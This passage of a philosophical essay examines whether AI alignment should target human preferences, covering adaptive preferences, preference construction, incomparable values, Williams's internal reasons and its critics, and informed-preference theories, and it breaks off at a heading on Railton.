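People may become indifferent between options as some become unavailable, but their preferences shouldn't reverse. In Elster's example, a free civilian would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard to being free, and being free to being a prisoner. Both rankings are complete and transitive, so judging either one alone by the standards of formal rationality would not reveal a problem.

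The test requires knowing the person's preferences under both sets of options, and people who have always been poor may never have had a second set. Elster admits that he has no general criterion for when a want is a person's own. His partial criterion is that if a person knows she is free to do something and free not to do it, then necessity hasn't produced her wish to do it.

His main example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people are contented before it, and industry then raises their wants faster than their means. The numbers below are invented but fit his assumptions. They show the total satisfaction people would get from each way of life, first with their old wants and then with their new ones.

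| | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | Industrial life with wider benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the old wants | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| With the new wants | 2 | 6 | 9 |

If only the order of people's preferences counts, we can't say whether industrialisation was an improvement, because people preferred the old life before it and the new life after it. If total satisfaction counts, the old life scores higher, by 10 to 6. Elster rejects that conclusion because he thinks people who have stopped resigning themselves to their lot have gained something, even if they are more frustrated, and that a large enough gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of satisfaction.

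How much this case counts against preferences depends on why people were frustrated. They might have been released from adaptive preferences, or they might have formed wildly optimistic expectations. In the second case, a preferentist could dismiss the frustration as the product of a mistake. Elster concedes that the two causes are hard to separate and that this leaves a gap in his argument. The same difficulty affects a classic finding that American soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where promotion was more likely. Either cause would explain this, and either way, complaints alone would have been a bad guide to which branch offered better prospects.

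Poverty and discrimination make the problem more serious. Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, observed that someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone from a more fortunate background. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for the point that preferences adapt to what is available. Sen and Williams note that a person under a severely oppressive regime may also lack the courage to desire freedom. Gabriel worries that an AI system that responds to such preferences will act on data that entrenched discrimination has already distorted. If a woman asks only for jobs that she thinks people like her can get, a system that fulfills her request perfectly will help keep her in those jobs. Because these errors lean in one direction, collecting more choices from the same people won't average them out.

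### Four theses about AI and preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* brings these older arguments to bear on AI. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and their co-authors Franklin and Ashton attribute four theses to the preferentist approach:

- Approximate maximisation of preference satisfaction is a good model of human behaviour, and a utility or reward function can represent the preferences.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
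- An AI system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system aligned with several people acts to satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four. Someone who thinks people are too erratic for any such model could reject the first view and still accept the third. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four as general accounts and argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles. They describe their arguments as brief and don't claim that any is decisive.

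Their objection to the claim that preferences represent values belongs mainly with the first thesis. They see a ranking as only the last step in constructing a preference, and propose modelling the process in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The writer choosing between two comments on her story might assess each for honesty, kindness and usefulness, weigh those assessments, and then click on one.

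If people construct at least some of their preferences when asked, how they are asked can affect their answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whose work on preference construction Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, studied choices between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the odds when choosing and on the prize when pricing. Neither procedure is obviously the one that reveals what people preferred all along. According to Daniel Kahneman's research, people's stated preferences about an experience can also vary with when they are asked.

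What a rating measures also depends on what AI developers ask raters to judge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example how well it follows the instructions. A rater can judge that one diet plan follows the instructions better while thinking that nobody should follow either plan. Her choice correctly answers the developers' question but is almost no evidence of what she values in a diet.

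People don't construct their preferences from nothing. Almost everyone prefers health to illness, however the question is worded. A habit may also be the stored result of an old evaluation, in which case it still reflects what the person valued when she formed it. Preferences are least reliable as a measure of values when choices are unfamiliar or pit one value against another, and a general-purpose assistant will encounter many such choices.

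### What a ranking leaves out

Many of the standards people use to evaluate options are thick concepts, meaning that they combine description with evaluation. Someone who calls a remark cruel describes it as causing or enjoying someone's pain, and also condemns it. Honesty, beauty, humour and health are thick concepts too. Preference is thin by comparison, because "she prefers this" means only that she ranks it higher, without indicating why.

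Suppose two people each prefer the first of two draft letters, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. Their rankings are identical, so a system that records only rankings cannot tell the two people apart. But they would disagree if offered a long honest letter and a short evasive one.

A defender can reply that the new choice has revealed the difference, so a system could recover people's reasons by collecting enough comparisons. This is partly right, since one standard technique treats values such as honesty and brevity as features of an option and learns how much weight each person gives them. But someone has to work out what the features are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with what the field already knows, and judging whether an action is helpful means estimating what the other person was trying to do.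 Measuring the paper or the action alone would not be enough. They think decisions may provide too little information about such concepts, and that language models may learn more about them from ordinary text, where people use the words and argue over them. If so, the problem is mainly relying on preferences alone, rather than using them at all.

### Values with no common scale

The utility theorem assumes that a person can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to one with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, because the options are good and bad in different ways. Philosophers call her values incommensurable if no common scale exists for weighing them. The result is a preferential gap, in which she neither prefers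 one option to the other nor ranks them equally.

The small-improvement argument is the standard argument that she can prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. Call the options Stay and Leave, and let Stay⁺ be Stay with an extra £200 a year.

1. She prefers neither Stay nor Leave to the other.
2. She prefers Stay⁺ to Stay, since it is the same life with a little more money.
3. If she were indifferent between Stay and Leave, she would have to prefer Stay⁺ to Leave, because it beats something that ties with Leave.
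4. But she doesn't prefer Stay⁺ to Leave. An extra £200 does nothing to settle a choice between freedom and security.
5. So she is not indifferent between Stay and Leave, and her preferences are incomplete.

Someone indifferent between two identical tins of soup would take the one with a penny off. One objection to the argument is that either Stay or Leave may be better for her, and she doesn't know which. That may be true, but it concerns the options and not her attitudes. If a preference is her judgement about which option is better, she has no preference, because she hasn't made that judgement.

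No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give Leave the same number as both Stay and Stay⁺, because she has no preference between Leave and either of them. But it would also have to give Stay⁺ a higher number than Stay.

A reward model trained on choices will still assign each option a number. Suppose people with her preferences compare each pair equally often. They choose Stay⁺ over Stay 95% of the time, but split evenly between Leave and either of the other two because they have no preference there. The table compares their choices with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards.

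| Comparison | Actual choices | Best-fitting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stay⁺ over Stay | 95% | 79% |
| Stay⁺ over Leave | 50% | 66% |
| Leave over Stay | 50% | 66% |

All three predictions are wrong, and more data of the same kind won't correct them. The model understates the one preference these people have and also attributes to them two that they don't have. A system that maximised the rewards would steer them towards Stay⁺ over Leave, even though they haven't formed a preference between the two.

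Some decision theorists think that a rational person would have no such gaps, because a dealer could exploit them. Suppose she swaps Stay⁺ for Leave, and then Leave for Stay, each time accepting an option she ranks no lower than the one she gives up. She ends up with Stay, which she likes less than Stay⁺. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up Stay⁺, she would refuse Stay. The drawback of this rule is that what she may accept depends on what she gave up earlier as well as on what is now on offer. Thornley was writing about how advanced AI systems would behave and took no position on what rationality requires of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues further conclude that rational people can have incomplete preferences, and they cite experiments in which people do.

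They also say the problem is small for people buying groceries or planning a trip, who usually have a clear enough idea of how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. A single number may represent those preferences well. The objection is strongest for an assistant that helps the same person with her shopping, her career and her mother's care.

### The reply that these are not her real preferences

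A preferentist can accept most of these cases and deny that they count against her view. She would say that Tom's evenings in and the volunteer's Saturdays are problems for revealed preferences, while clicks that depend on the wording of a question are problems for stated ones. In her view, AI should satisfy a person's preferences all things considered. If Tom took everything he cares about into account, he would rank dinner with his friend first, so his preference in this wider sense already includes his value.

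The reply handles commitment and many cases of habit and framing well, but it is weaker on adaptation. The fox may consider everything that seems relevant to him and still rank the grapes last, because his confinement has changed what seems relevant. Telling him more about grapes might help, but Elster's camp guard may already know all the facts. The reply also doesn't resolve preferential gaps, since the woman deciding whether to emigrate has considered everything and still has no ranking, and any ranking would leave out the reasons behind it.

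The reply also makes preferences harder to measure, because preferences in the wider sense include values by definition but, like Hausman's total evaluations, can't be read from behaviour. Sen and Williams describe a similar difficulty in economics. Economists define utility by what people choose and also take it to measure how well off people are. The word "prefer" makes this easy to miss because it can mean either choosing something or being better off with it. Whether people are better off with what they choose is an empirical question that a definition can't settle, and Sen and Williams call the evidence inconclusive at best. They add that "whatever is most valuable" is a sensible answer to the question of what to choose, but answering "whatever I would choose" when asked what is most valuable leaves the idea of valuing with no content.

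A theory can legitimately involve things that nobody can observe directly. Doctors can't see pain, but they learn about it from what patients say and do. A preferentist can treat considered preferences the same way. But then a person's choices are only evidence of what she prefers, and designers have to weigh them against other evidence.

The claim that preferences constitute a person's values is the least defensible of the three. It is false of revealed and stated preferences, and for considered preferences it is little more than a matter of definition. The weaker claim, that preferences represent values adequately, is true when someone is choosing groceries but not when she is deciding whether to emigrate. The claim that preferences are the right target needs a separate argument, because it may rest on a person's authority over her own life. Tom is entitled to stay in on a Friday even if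 doing so goes against his values, and an assistant that sent him a taxi uninvited would be overstepping.

Preferences are still evidence of values, since this follows from the first premise of the case against them. But some preferences are better evidence than others. Tom's daily trips to the hospital took effort and broke his routine, so habit can't explain them. They are a much better guide to what he thinks of his friend than any number of evenings in front of the television.

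## Whether reason can criticise a person's ends: Bernard Williams and his critics

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He meant that reasoning can discover facts and work out means, but cannot by itself give anyone a goal. On his view, it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Hume allowed that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that won't work, but he thought that even then the fault lies in the belief.

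If Hume is right, reason has no standard for judging ends in themselves. A person with coherent preferences who puts ruin first may have no false beliefs about it, so reasoning could not show her that she is mistaken. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) defended a version of Hume's view that gives reason a larger role, and much of the later debate about whether reason can criticise ends has been a response to his work.

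### Internal reasons

Williams begins *Internal and external reasons* (1979) with two readings of the sentence "She has a reason to do it". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if doing it would serve some motive she has. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are.

The simplest internal theory holds that a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would satisfy one of her desires. Williams thinks this is too crude, and one of his improvements is to widen the range of motives. He says each person has a subjective motivational set, or S, which contains her desires but also her loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation. These motives need not be selfish. Tom, who values his oldest friendship but stays at home on Fridays, has loyalty to his friend in his S even while he prefers to watch television.

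Williams also holds that a desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the act would satisfy it. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that he believes contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he does, and he acts rationally relative to that belief. But Williams says he has no reason to drink it and only thinks he does.

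It follows that people can be wrong about their own reasons. They can also have reasons they don't know about, such as the man's reason to put the bottle down. Williams adds that the unknown fact has to be fairly close to what the person is doing. If it is remote, we would say only that the person would have a reason if they knew it.

People discover their internal reasons by deliberating, and Williams thinks deliberation includes much more than finding means to ends. Someone may look for the most convenient or pleasant way to get what she wants, or see that she can fit in two things by doing one of them first. When her aims conflict, she may ask which matters more to her, and Williams notes that she can do this without measuring both on a common scale. If an aim is vague, such as having an entertaining evening, she may need to decide what would count as one. So she can criticise one of her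 aims in the light of the others, even without an outside standard for ends.

Vividly imagining something can also remove a desire or create one. A man who longs to live on a remote island may lose the desire when he pictures February there, with the ferry cancelled and nobody to talk to. Other people can help by describing what he has overlooked. Williams therefore thinks deliberation can change a person's S, and he sets no sharp limit on how far the changes can go. In his view there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion".

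In later work he summed up the view as the condition that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a sound deliberative route to it from her S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), many readers miss that this is officially only a necessary condition. Williams did not argue in these essays that every desire gives a person a reason, although he remarked elsewhere that wanting to do something is "of course" a reason for doing it. A person can also have a reason to do something without having most reason to do it, as when she has a reason to go to a party but a much better one to stay with a sick child.

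The condition has an uncomfortable result when people don't want what they need. A patient may have no interest in taking the medicine that would keep him well. If he has no false beliefs and no deliberation from his existing motives would change his mind, Williams accepts that the patient has no reason to take it. Williams adds that these are strong assumptions and that we seldom know they are true. People who insist that such a patient has a reason to take his medicine may well be thinking that he must, at some level, want to be healthy.

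### The argument against external reasons

Williams takes his main example from Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave". Owen's family tell him that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride demands it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his S would lead him to enlist. His family know this and still think there is a reason for him to join, so they must mean an external reason.

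Williams's argument that there is no such reason can be set out as follows:

1. If something is a reason for action, people must be able to act for that reason, and it must then help to explain what they do.
2. The truth of the family's claim could not by itself explain Owen's joining the army, because the claim was supposed to be just as true when he had no wish to join.
3. What could explain it is Owen's coming to believe that the family tradition is a reason to join.
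4. A man who believes this already has a motive to join, so he now has an internal reason. To find out what is special about an external reason, we have to ask how he could come to believe in it.
5. Stirring speeches from his family might do it, but a defender of external reasons needs more than that. Owen must acquire the belief, and the motive with it, because he is considering the matter correctly.
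6. So the family's claim has to imply that Owen would want to join if he deliberated rationally, whatever he wanted at the start.
7. But deliberation has to start from some motive. If sound deliberation from Owen's existing motives would lead him to the army, he had an internal reason all along. If it wouldn't, he has nothing from which to reach the new motive.

Williams considers one possible solution, which is that every rational person has a general desire to do whatever there is reason to do, and Owen's new belief would activate that desire. He replies that this only postpones the question of what Owen would be believing when he came to believe that there was a reason.

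Williams concludes that external reason statements are false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of making another point. Someone who tells Owen that he has a reason to enlist may be hoping that he cares about the family more than he admits, or may mean only that things would be better if he joined. If the speaker rejects both interpretations and still implies that Owen is being irrational, Williams calls the charge "bluff".

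Williams does not think his view puts people beyond criticism. We can still call a man cruel, selfish, inconsiderate or imprudent. He says the trouble with a thoroughly egoistic person is not usually irrationality.

### Procedural, structural and substantive rationality

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams says we can define a kind of rationality that isn't purely egoistic, and one that isn't purely a matter of means and ends. But he says we can't define one in which what is rational for a person is in no way relative to her existing motives. He does not contrast "formal" with "substantive" rationality in the paper.

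The contrast between procedural and substantive rationality comes from readers of Williams such as Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who argued in *Reasons and motivation* (1997) that we should regard all reasons as external. A procedurally rational person deliberates properly, which might mean getting the facts right and imagining the alternatives. She can do this whatever her aims are. A substantively rational person must also care about certain things, such as her own well-being. By this classification, Williams requires only procedural rationality.

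Structural rationality, as the philosopher Alex Worsnip and others use the term, is narrower because it concerns only whether a person's attitudes cohere. The man with the bottle of petrol is structurally rational, since he wants gin, believes the bottle contains it and intends to drink from it. But Williams says he has no reason to drink what is in the bottle. Calling Williams's standard "formal" is therefore slightly misleading, because it tests a person's ends against the facts, her other motives and what she can imagine, though never against an independent standard of what is worth wanting. The sociologist Max Weber used "formal" and "substantive" differently again. He called an economy formally rational to the extent that it runs on numerical calculation and substantively rational to the extent that it serves some set of ultimate values.

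Philosophers had good grounds for distinguishing whether a person's attitudes are coherent from what she has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example adapted from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983). Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but she doesn't intend to use one, so her attitudes are incoherent. If this incoherence meant she was ignoring a strong reason to use a cleaver, she could create reasons for a gruesome murder just by deciding to commit one. Darwall's solution was to treat the demand for coherence as separate from any claim about her reasons. Many philosophers now add that Jo can satisfy the demand equally well by giving up her intention to murder Jay.

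The separation also lets people with very different views agree that someone is incoherent. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Ravi believes both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he shouldn't hold both.

Some philosophers deny that coherence is a separate standard. They say that an incoherent person's only fault is always that she responds wrongly to at least one of her reasons. One problem for this view is the case of a woman whose reasons permit her to go to the supermarket but don't require it, and who knows that she would have to cycle there. She may intend to go, and she may also not intend to cycle, but she shouldn't combine the two. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, go further and argue that structural rationality isn't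 a matter of responding to reasons of any kind.

Others, including John Broome, think that only coherence should be called "rationality". This dispute may be partly about words. Someone who takes Broome's view can agree with Parfit that people have decisive reasons to avoid agony, but decline to call those who ignore these reasons irrational. Williams disagrees with Parfit about the reasons themselves, because he denies that a person has such a reason unless it connects with something in her subjective motivational set (her S).

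### Korsgaard on being unmoved by a reason

In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished two doubts about reason. The first, about content, is whether any principles of reason could tell people which ends to have. The second, about motivation, is whether reasoning could ever move people to act without a desire they already have. Followers of Hume often use the second doubt to support the first, but Korsgaard argued that the second has no independent force.

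Korsgaard accepts that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as those people are rational. A man with toothache may want the pain to stop and know that he has to phone the dentist, but be too depressed to do it. He still has a reason to phone, and his failure shows that he isn't fully rational at the moment. Similarly, a woman who is unmoved by the thought that a stranger needs her help may have no reason to help, or she may have one and be failing to respond to it. We can't tell which without first knowing what the principles of reason are, which is the question about content.

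The same point applies to Williams's argument. Suppose, as Kant thought, that anyone who deliberates at all is committed to certain moral principles. Then a sound deliberative route would lead to those principles from every possible S, including Owen Wingrave's. The principles would give everyone internal reasons that nobody could escape by not caring, which is what people wanted from external reasons.

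Williams accepted this. He came to describe Kant's view as "a limiting case of internalism", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. It adds that a follower of Aristotle or Aquinas could make a similar claim by appealing to motives that all human beings share by nature. So the argument about Owen is not enough to show that reason cannot criticise a person's ends. Williams also has to show that no motive is shared by everyone who can deliberate, which he tried to do with separate arguments against Kant's and Aristotle's accounts.

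Korsgaard and others have also questioned whether Hume's followers can reject rational standards for ends while accepting, as most of them do, that people ought to take the means to their ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement to take the means is itself an objective norm, because it applies to people whether or not they care about being consistent. Anyone who rejects standards for ends on the ground that science has no place for objective norms needs to explain why this norm is an exception. Hume himself may have rejected the requirement too. And if an end is not worth achieving in any way, it is hard to see why being necessary for that end should count in favour of an action.

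This is a problem for the view that reason judges means but never ends. It doesn't refute a more thorough sceptic who gives up both requirements. It also doesn't establish that everyone must have certain ends, which would take a further argument of the kind Kant attempted.

### McDowell on coming to see a reason

John McDowell questioned a different part of Williams's argument, the assumption that if Owen comes to recognise a reason by considering the matter correctly, he must do so by deliberating from what he already wants. In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), McDowell replied that people can come to see things correctly without reasoning their way there, through a good upbringing or something more like a conversion. He described the change as "the acquisition of a way of seeing things".

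Suppose a man who grew up taking no notice of waiters spends a summer working in a restaurant. Afterwards, he notices when a waiter is exhausted, and it matters to him. He did not derive this concern from his earlier aims. It seems natural to say that he has noticed a reason to be considerate that was there all along.

Williams's defenders can reply that his view already allows for this, because if the man could have come to care by imagining a waiter's day, he had a sound deliberative route from his old S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that McDowell's theory may not be about external reasons, because seeing something in the ordinary sense adds to a person's internal reasons. But this reply covers only people who could come to care by imagining. If a man would remain indifferent to waiters whatever he imagined, McDowell, unlike Williams, can still say that he has a reason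 to treat them decently.

Williams also objected to working out a person's reasons from how a better person would see things. A compulsive gambler has a reason to stay away from a casino because he lacks self-control, while someone with perfect self-control could spend a pleasant evening there with friends. McDowell could answer that a good judge would take the gambler's weakness into account and see that he should stay at home.

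This answer depends heavily on who counts as a good judge. Owen's family could also use McDowell's words to say that Owen has not yet learned to see what the family tradition means, and that a proper upbringing would have shown him. McDowell can say that they are wrong about the army, and most readers would agree, but he can't prove it by a neutral method that the family would have to accept. The lack of such a method doesn't show that there are no reasons to see. But anyone who claims to see another person's reasons better than that person does needs some way to justify the claim other than conviction, which Owen's family also has.

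### Parfit's agony argument

Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, divides theories of practical reasons into two groups. On desire-based theories, all of a person's reasons come from her desires or aims, or from what she would want after informed deliberation. On value-based theories, reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. For example, the fact that calling an ambulance might save someone's life is a reason to call one, even if the caller has no desire to help.

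Parfit separates reasons, which depend on the facts, from rationality, which depends on what the person believes. If a man falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump from the window into the canal, although he has no reason to jump.

Parfit thinks desire-based theories are mistaken, and that so many economists and philosophers accept them because they usually agree with value-based theories about whether a person has a reason to act. Most of what people want is worth having to some extent, and getting it often brings pleasure or saves them from frustration. But the theories can disagree about how strong a reason is. If a man longs for revenge on his brother and has only a faint wish for reconciliation, most desire-based theories imply that he has more reason to seek revenge, while value-based theories imply that he has more reason to seek whichever is more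 worth achieving. The theories disagree most deeply about whether people can have reasons to have their desires.

Parfit's agony argument, from *On What Matters* (2011), tests this. He imagines a man who knows that a future event will cause him a period of agony. Even after fully informed and procedurally rational deliberation, the man has no desire to avoid the agony, which would not frustrate any of his other present desires.

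1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
2. If all reasons depended on what a person presently wants, or would want after such deliberation, this man would have no reason to want to avoid it.
3. So not all reasons depend on this.

A defender of desire-based theories might reply that the man will want the agony to stop once it begins. He almost certainly will, but this helps the defender only if future desires give people reasons now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory that counts future desires is hard to keep stable. If a person's desires next year count even though he doesn't care about them now, it isn't clear why his neighbour's desires shouldn't count too.

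Another reply is that no real person is like this. Anyone who vividly imagined the agony would want to avoid it, so Williams's account would give him a reason to avoid it. This is very plausible as a claim about human beings, but Parfit needs only the possibility of such a man, because he is asking what makes agony a reason. If the man stayed indifferent whatever he imagined, Williams could call him imprudent but not irrational, which is also what he says about the patient who doesn't want his medicine.

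Someone who is sure of the first premise should accept Parfit's conclusion. Few theories of reasons, if any, are more certain than the claim that people have a reason to avoid agony. If agony is bad whatever a person wants, reason can criticise at least one kind of indifference. But the ends people argue over are rarely as clear as agony, and the argument doesn't settle whether someone should put her career before her friends, or whether the writer is right to care so much about writing well.

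### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's other well-known case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day of his future except Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. His only reason is that the agony will come on a Tuesday. He doesn't think that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and he has no superstition about them.

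A man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on Tuesdays can still have coherent preferences. Suppose that he gives every possible future a utility equal to minus the total pain he will feel on other days. An operation that causes 90 units of pain on a Tuesday then has a utility of 0, and one that causes 10 units on a Wednesday has a utility of −10, so he chooses the Tuesday operation. If he ranks lotteries by their expected utility, he satisfies the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so a critic who thinks he is irrational needs some standard besides coherence.

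In Parfit's version, however, the man does care about his pain once Tuesday has arrived. On Monday he might pay £5 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. At midnight he would pay another £5 to move it back, leaving him with his original appointment and £10 less. A defender of purely formal standards could therefore explain his apparent irrationality as a conflict between his preferences over time, without judging his ends.

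Sharon Street defends the Future-Tuesday agent in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so a coherent person with very strange values may have very strange reasons. Richard Chappell sets out her defence and criticises it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). As he explains, Street thinks that a man whose preferences change at midnight is almost like two people in conflict, with the Monday self plotting against the Tuesday self. She therefore considers a man who never minds Tuesday pain, even while he is feeling it.

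Street argues that once we picture this second man, whom Chappell calls Indy, in detail, he no longer seems so clearly irrational. On Tuesdays Indy feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it makes sense for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. He is indifferent to a kind of pain that he doesn't mind, and his psychology happens to produce it on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped caring about pain. To test for real indifference, we have to keep the experience the same and change only the day. So Chappell offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

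- On Tuesday, the machine will make him suffer intensely. It will also make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that his usual detachment doesn't protect him.
- On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sensible but cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays but no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that real Future-Tuesday indifference seems as irrational as ever.

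This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make the man seem reasonable, but it doesn't refute her underlying view. She can accept that Indy would choose the intense suffering and still say that he would be making no mistake by his own standards. In the end, Chappell appeals to intuition. Like Parfit, he takes the strong sense that such a man is irrational as evidence of a standard that the man violates. Street can explain the same reaction as a product of our own values, since almost all of us care about our suffering whatever day it comes. More detail about the man seems unlikely to settle which explanation is right.

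### What follows for satisfying preferences

Even if Williams and Street are right that a coherent person's ends are never irrational, it doesn't follow that an AI system ought to satisfy her preferences. Whether her ends are irrational is a separate question from whether others should help her achieve them. For example, a locksmith can agree that a burglar is rational and still refuse to teach him to open safes.

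To get from the first claim to the second, a preferentist needs a further principle, such as Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy or respect for people's authority over their own lives. But on Williams's view, someone has no reason to act on such a principle if nothing in her S would lead her to care about satisfying other people's preferences. So a designer who rejects external reasons can't claim that reason itself requires machines to satisfy preferences. He can say only that he and others care about satisfying preferences, and then he has to explain why they should care about it more than about things like honesty or friendship.

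Williams rejected both external reasons and utilitarianism, including the version that measures good by satisfied preferences. He also objected to Richard Hare's proposal to correct people's preferences before adding them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects his rejection of utilitarianism to his rejection of external reasons. Utilitarians ask each person to judge her own commitments impartially, from what Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". This asks her to act on reasons that may have no connection with anything she cares about. Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, also treats Williams's view of reasons as the key to his criticism of moral theory, and defends it with some adjustments.

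One of Williams's cases concerns George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who opposes chemical weapons. Someone offers him a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post and push the research further. A calculation of satisfied preferences may well favour his accepting. A utilitarian could try to avoid this result by giving more weight to George's distress, but Williams thinks that would miss the point, because George's opposition to these weapons is part of what he lives by, and he stops taking it seriously once he treats it as one more quantity in the total.

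Williams thought that criticism of other people's ends was more than an expression of taste. He held that people who share a thick concept such as brutality can know that an act is brutal. So designers who want an assistant to refuse to help a man terrorise his family can correctly say that what he wants is brutal. They need not show that he is irrational, or that he would change his mind if he thought it over. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about a bank robber who cares about nothing he would gain by staying honest. He may have no internal reason to leave banks alone, but the demand that he do so can rest on some other people's reasons for wanting no bank robberies.

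Most of the cases that are problems for preferentism don't depend on who is right about external reasons. The writer who chose praise for her short story wants to write well. That ambition is in her S, and if she thought about how to fulfil it, she would see that she has a reason to want criticism. Tom has an internal reason to visit his friend, and would see it if he learned that the invitations were sincere. A woman who applies only for the jobs she thinks people like her can get may be wrong about her prospects, or may never have let herself imagine anything better. Williams can say that all three have reasons their choices don't reflect.

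External reasons are needed only for people like the patient who doesn't want to be well, or the person who puts ruin first and would still do so after any amount of reflection and imagination. Parfit, unlike Williams, can say that such a person has a reason to want something better. But even if Parfit is right, that doesn't settle whether anyone may act on that reason against her will. Doctors still ask for a patient's consent when they are sure he has every reason to take his medicine.

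## Preferences corrected by information and reflection

A middle position, meant to correct the failings of actual preferences, is that an AI system should aim at what a person would prefer if she were informed and thinking clearly. An assistant could then discount the click of the writer who chose praise for her short story, while still following her judgement rather than a company's theory of good writing. The position also offers an answer to Gabriel's question of what an AI system should do when the person instructing it lacks important information or reasons badly.

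Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that we find out which of two things is better for someone by asking which she prefers once she is fully acquainted with both. Many later philosophers developed versions that correct different things. Some versions need only facts and logic, so their standard is formal, while others depend on a substantive judgement that certain ends should not count.

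### Harsanyi's true preferences

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from his true ones. Manifest preferences show in his behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion, while true preferences are free of these faults. Harsanyi later called true preferences "informed preferences" and gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Drug A would cure him, so his informed preference is for A. This correction uses medical facts and Ron's own wish to get well, and its standard of rationality is formal.

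Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic compulsion to wash one's hands all day, or a taste that someone has pretended to have for so long that he now believes it is real. Excluding these preferences is less straightforward, because information may not change them. To say that the hand-washing goes against someone's true preferences, an observer needs some way to tell a compulsion from an unusually strong wish.

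Harsanyi's last correction excludes malice and other antisocial preferences, even when they are among a person's true preferences. The exclusion does not depend on any error by the person, and its standard is substantive.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Ron was wrong only about the means to his end. *On Preferences and Promises* (Regan, 1985) gives a similar case in which Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, who has moved to Los Angeles. Learning this changes Jones's travel plans but not his friendship with Brown. The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), also wanted to correct ultimate preferences, meaning preferences for things people want for their own sake.

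In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, and a desire counts as rational if it survives. Regan imagines an adult who longs for artistic achievement because, as a child, she misjudged what would please her parents. If her longing fades once she has fully absorbed this, Brandt would treat the longing as a mistake, even though she wanted the achievement for itself.

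The standard is still formal, since the treatment supplies facts and no ideals. But which preferences survive it depends on how people's minds happen to work. Someone may still fear spiders after learning the facts about them, or may lose a good ambition after learning that it has an embarrassing origin. The treatment isn't guaranteed to reduce cruelty either, because a man who vividly imagines his victim's pain may lose his taste for causing it or may enjoy it more.

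### Railton's fully informed adviser

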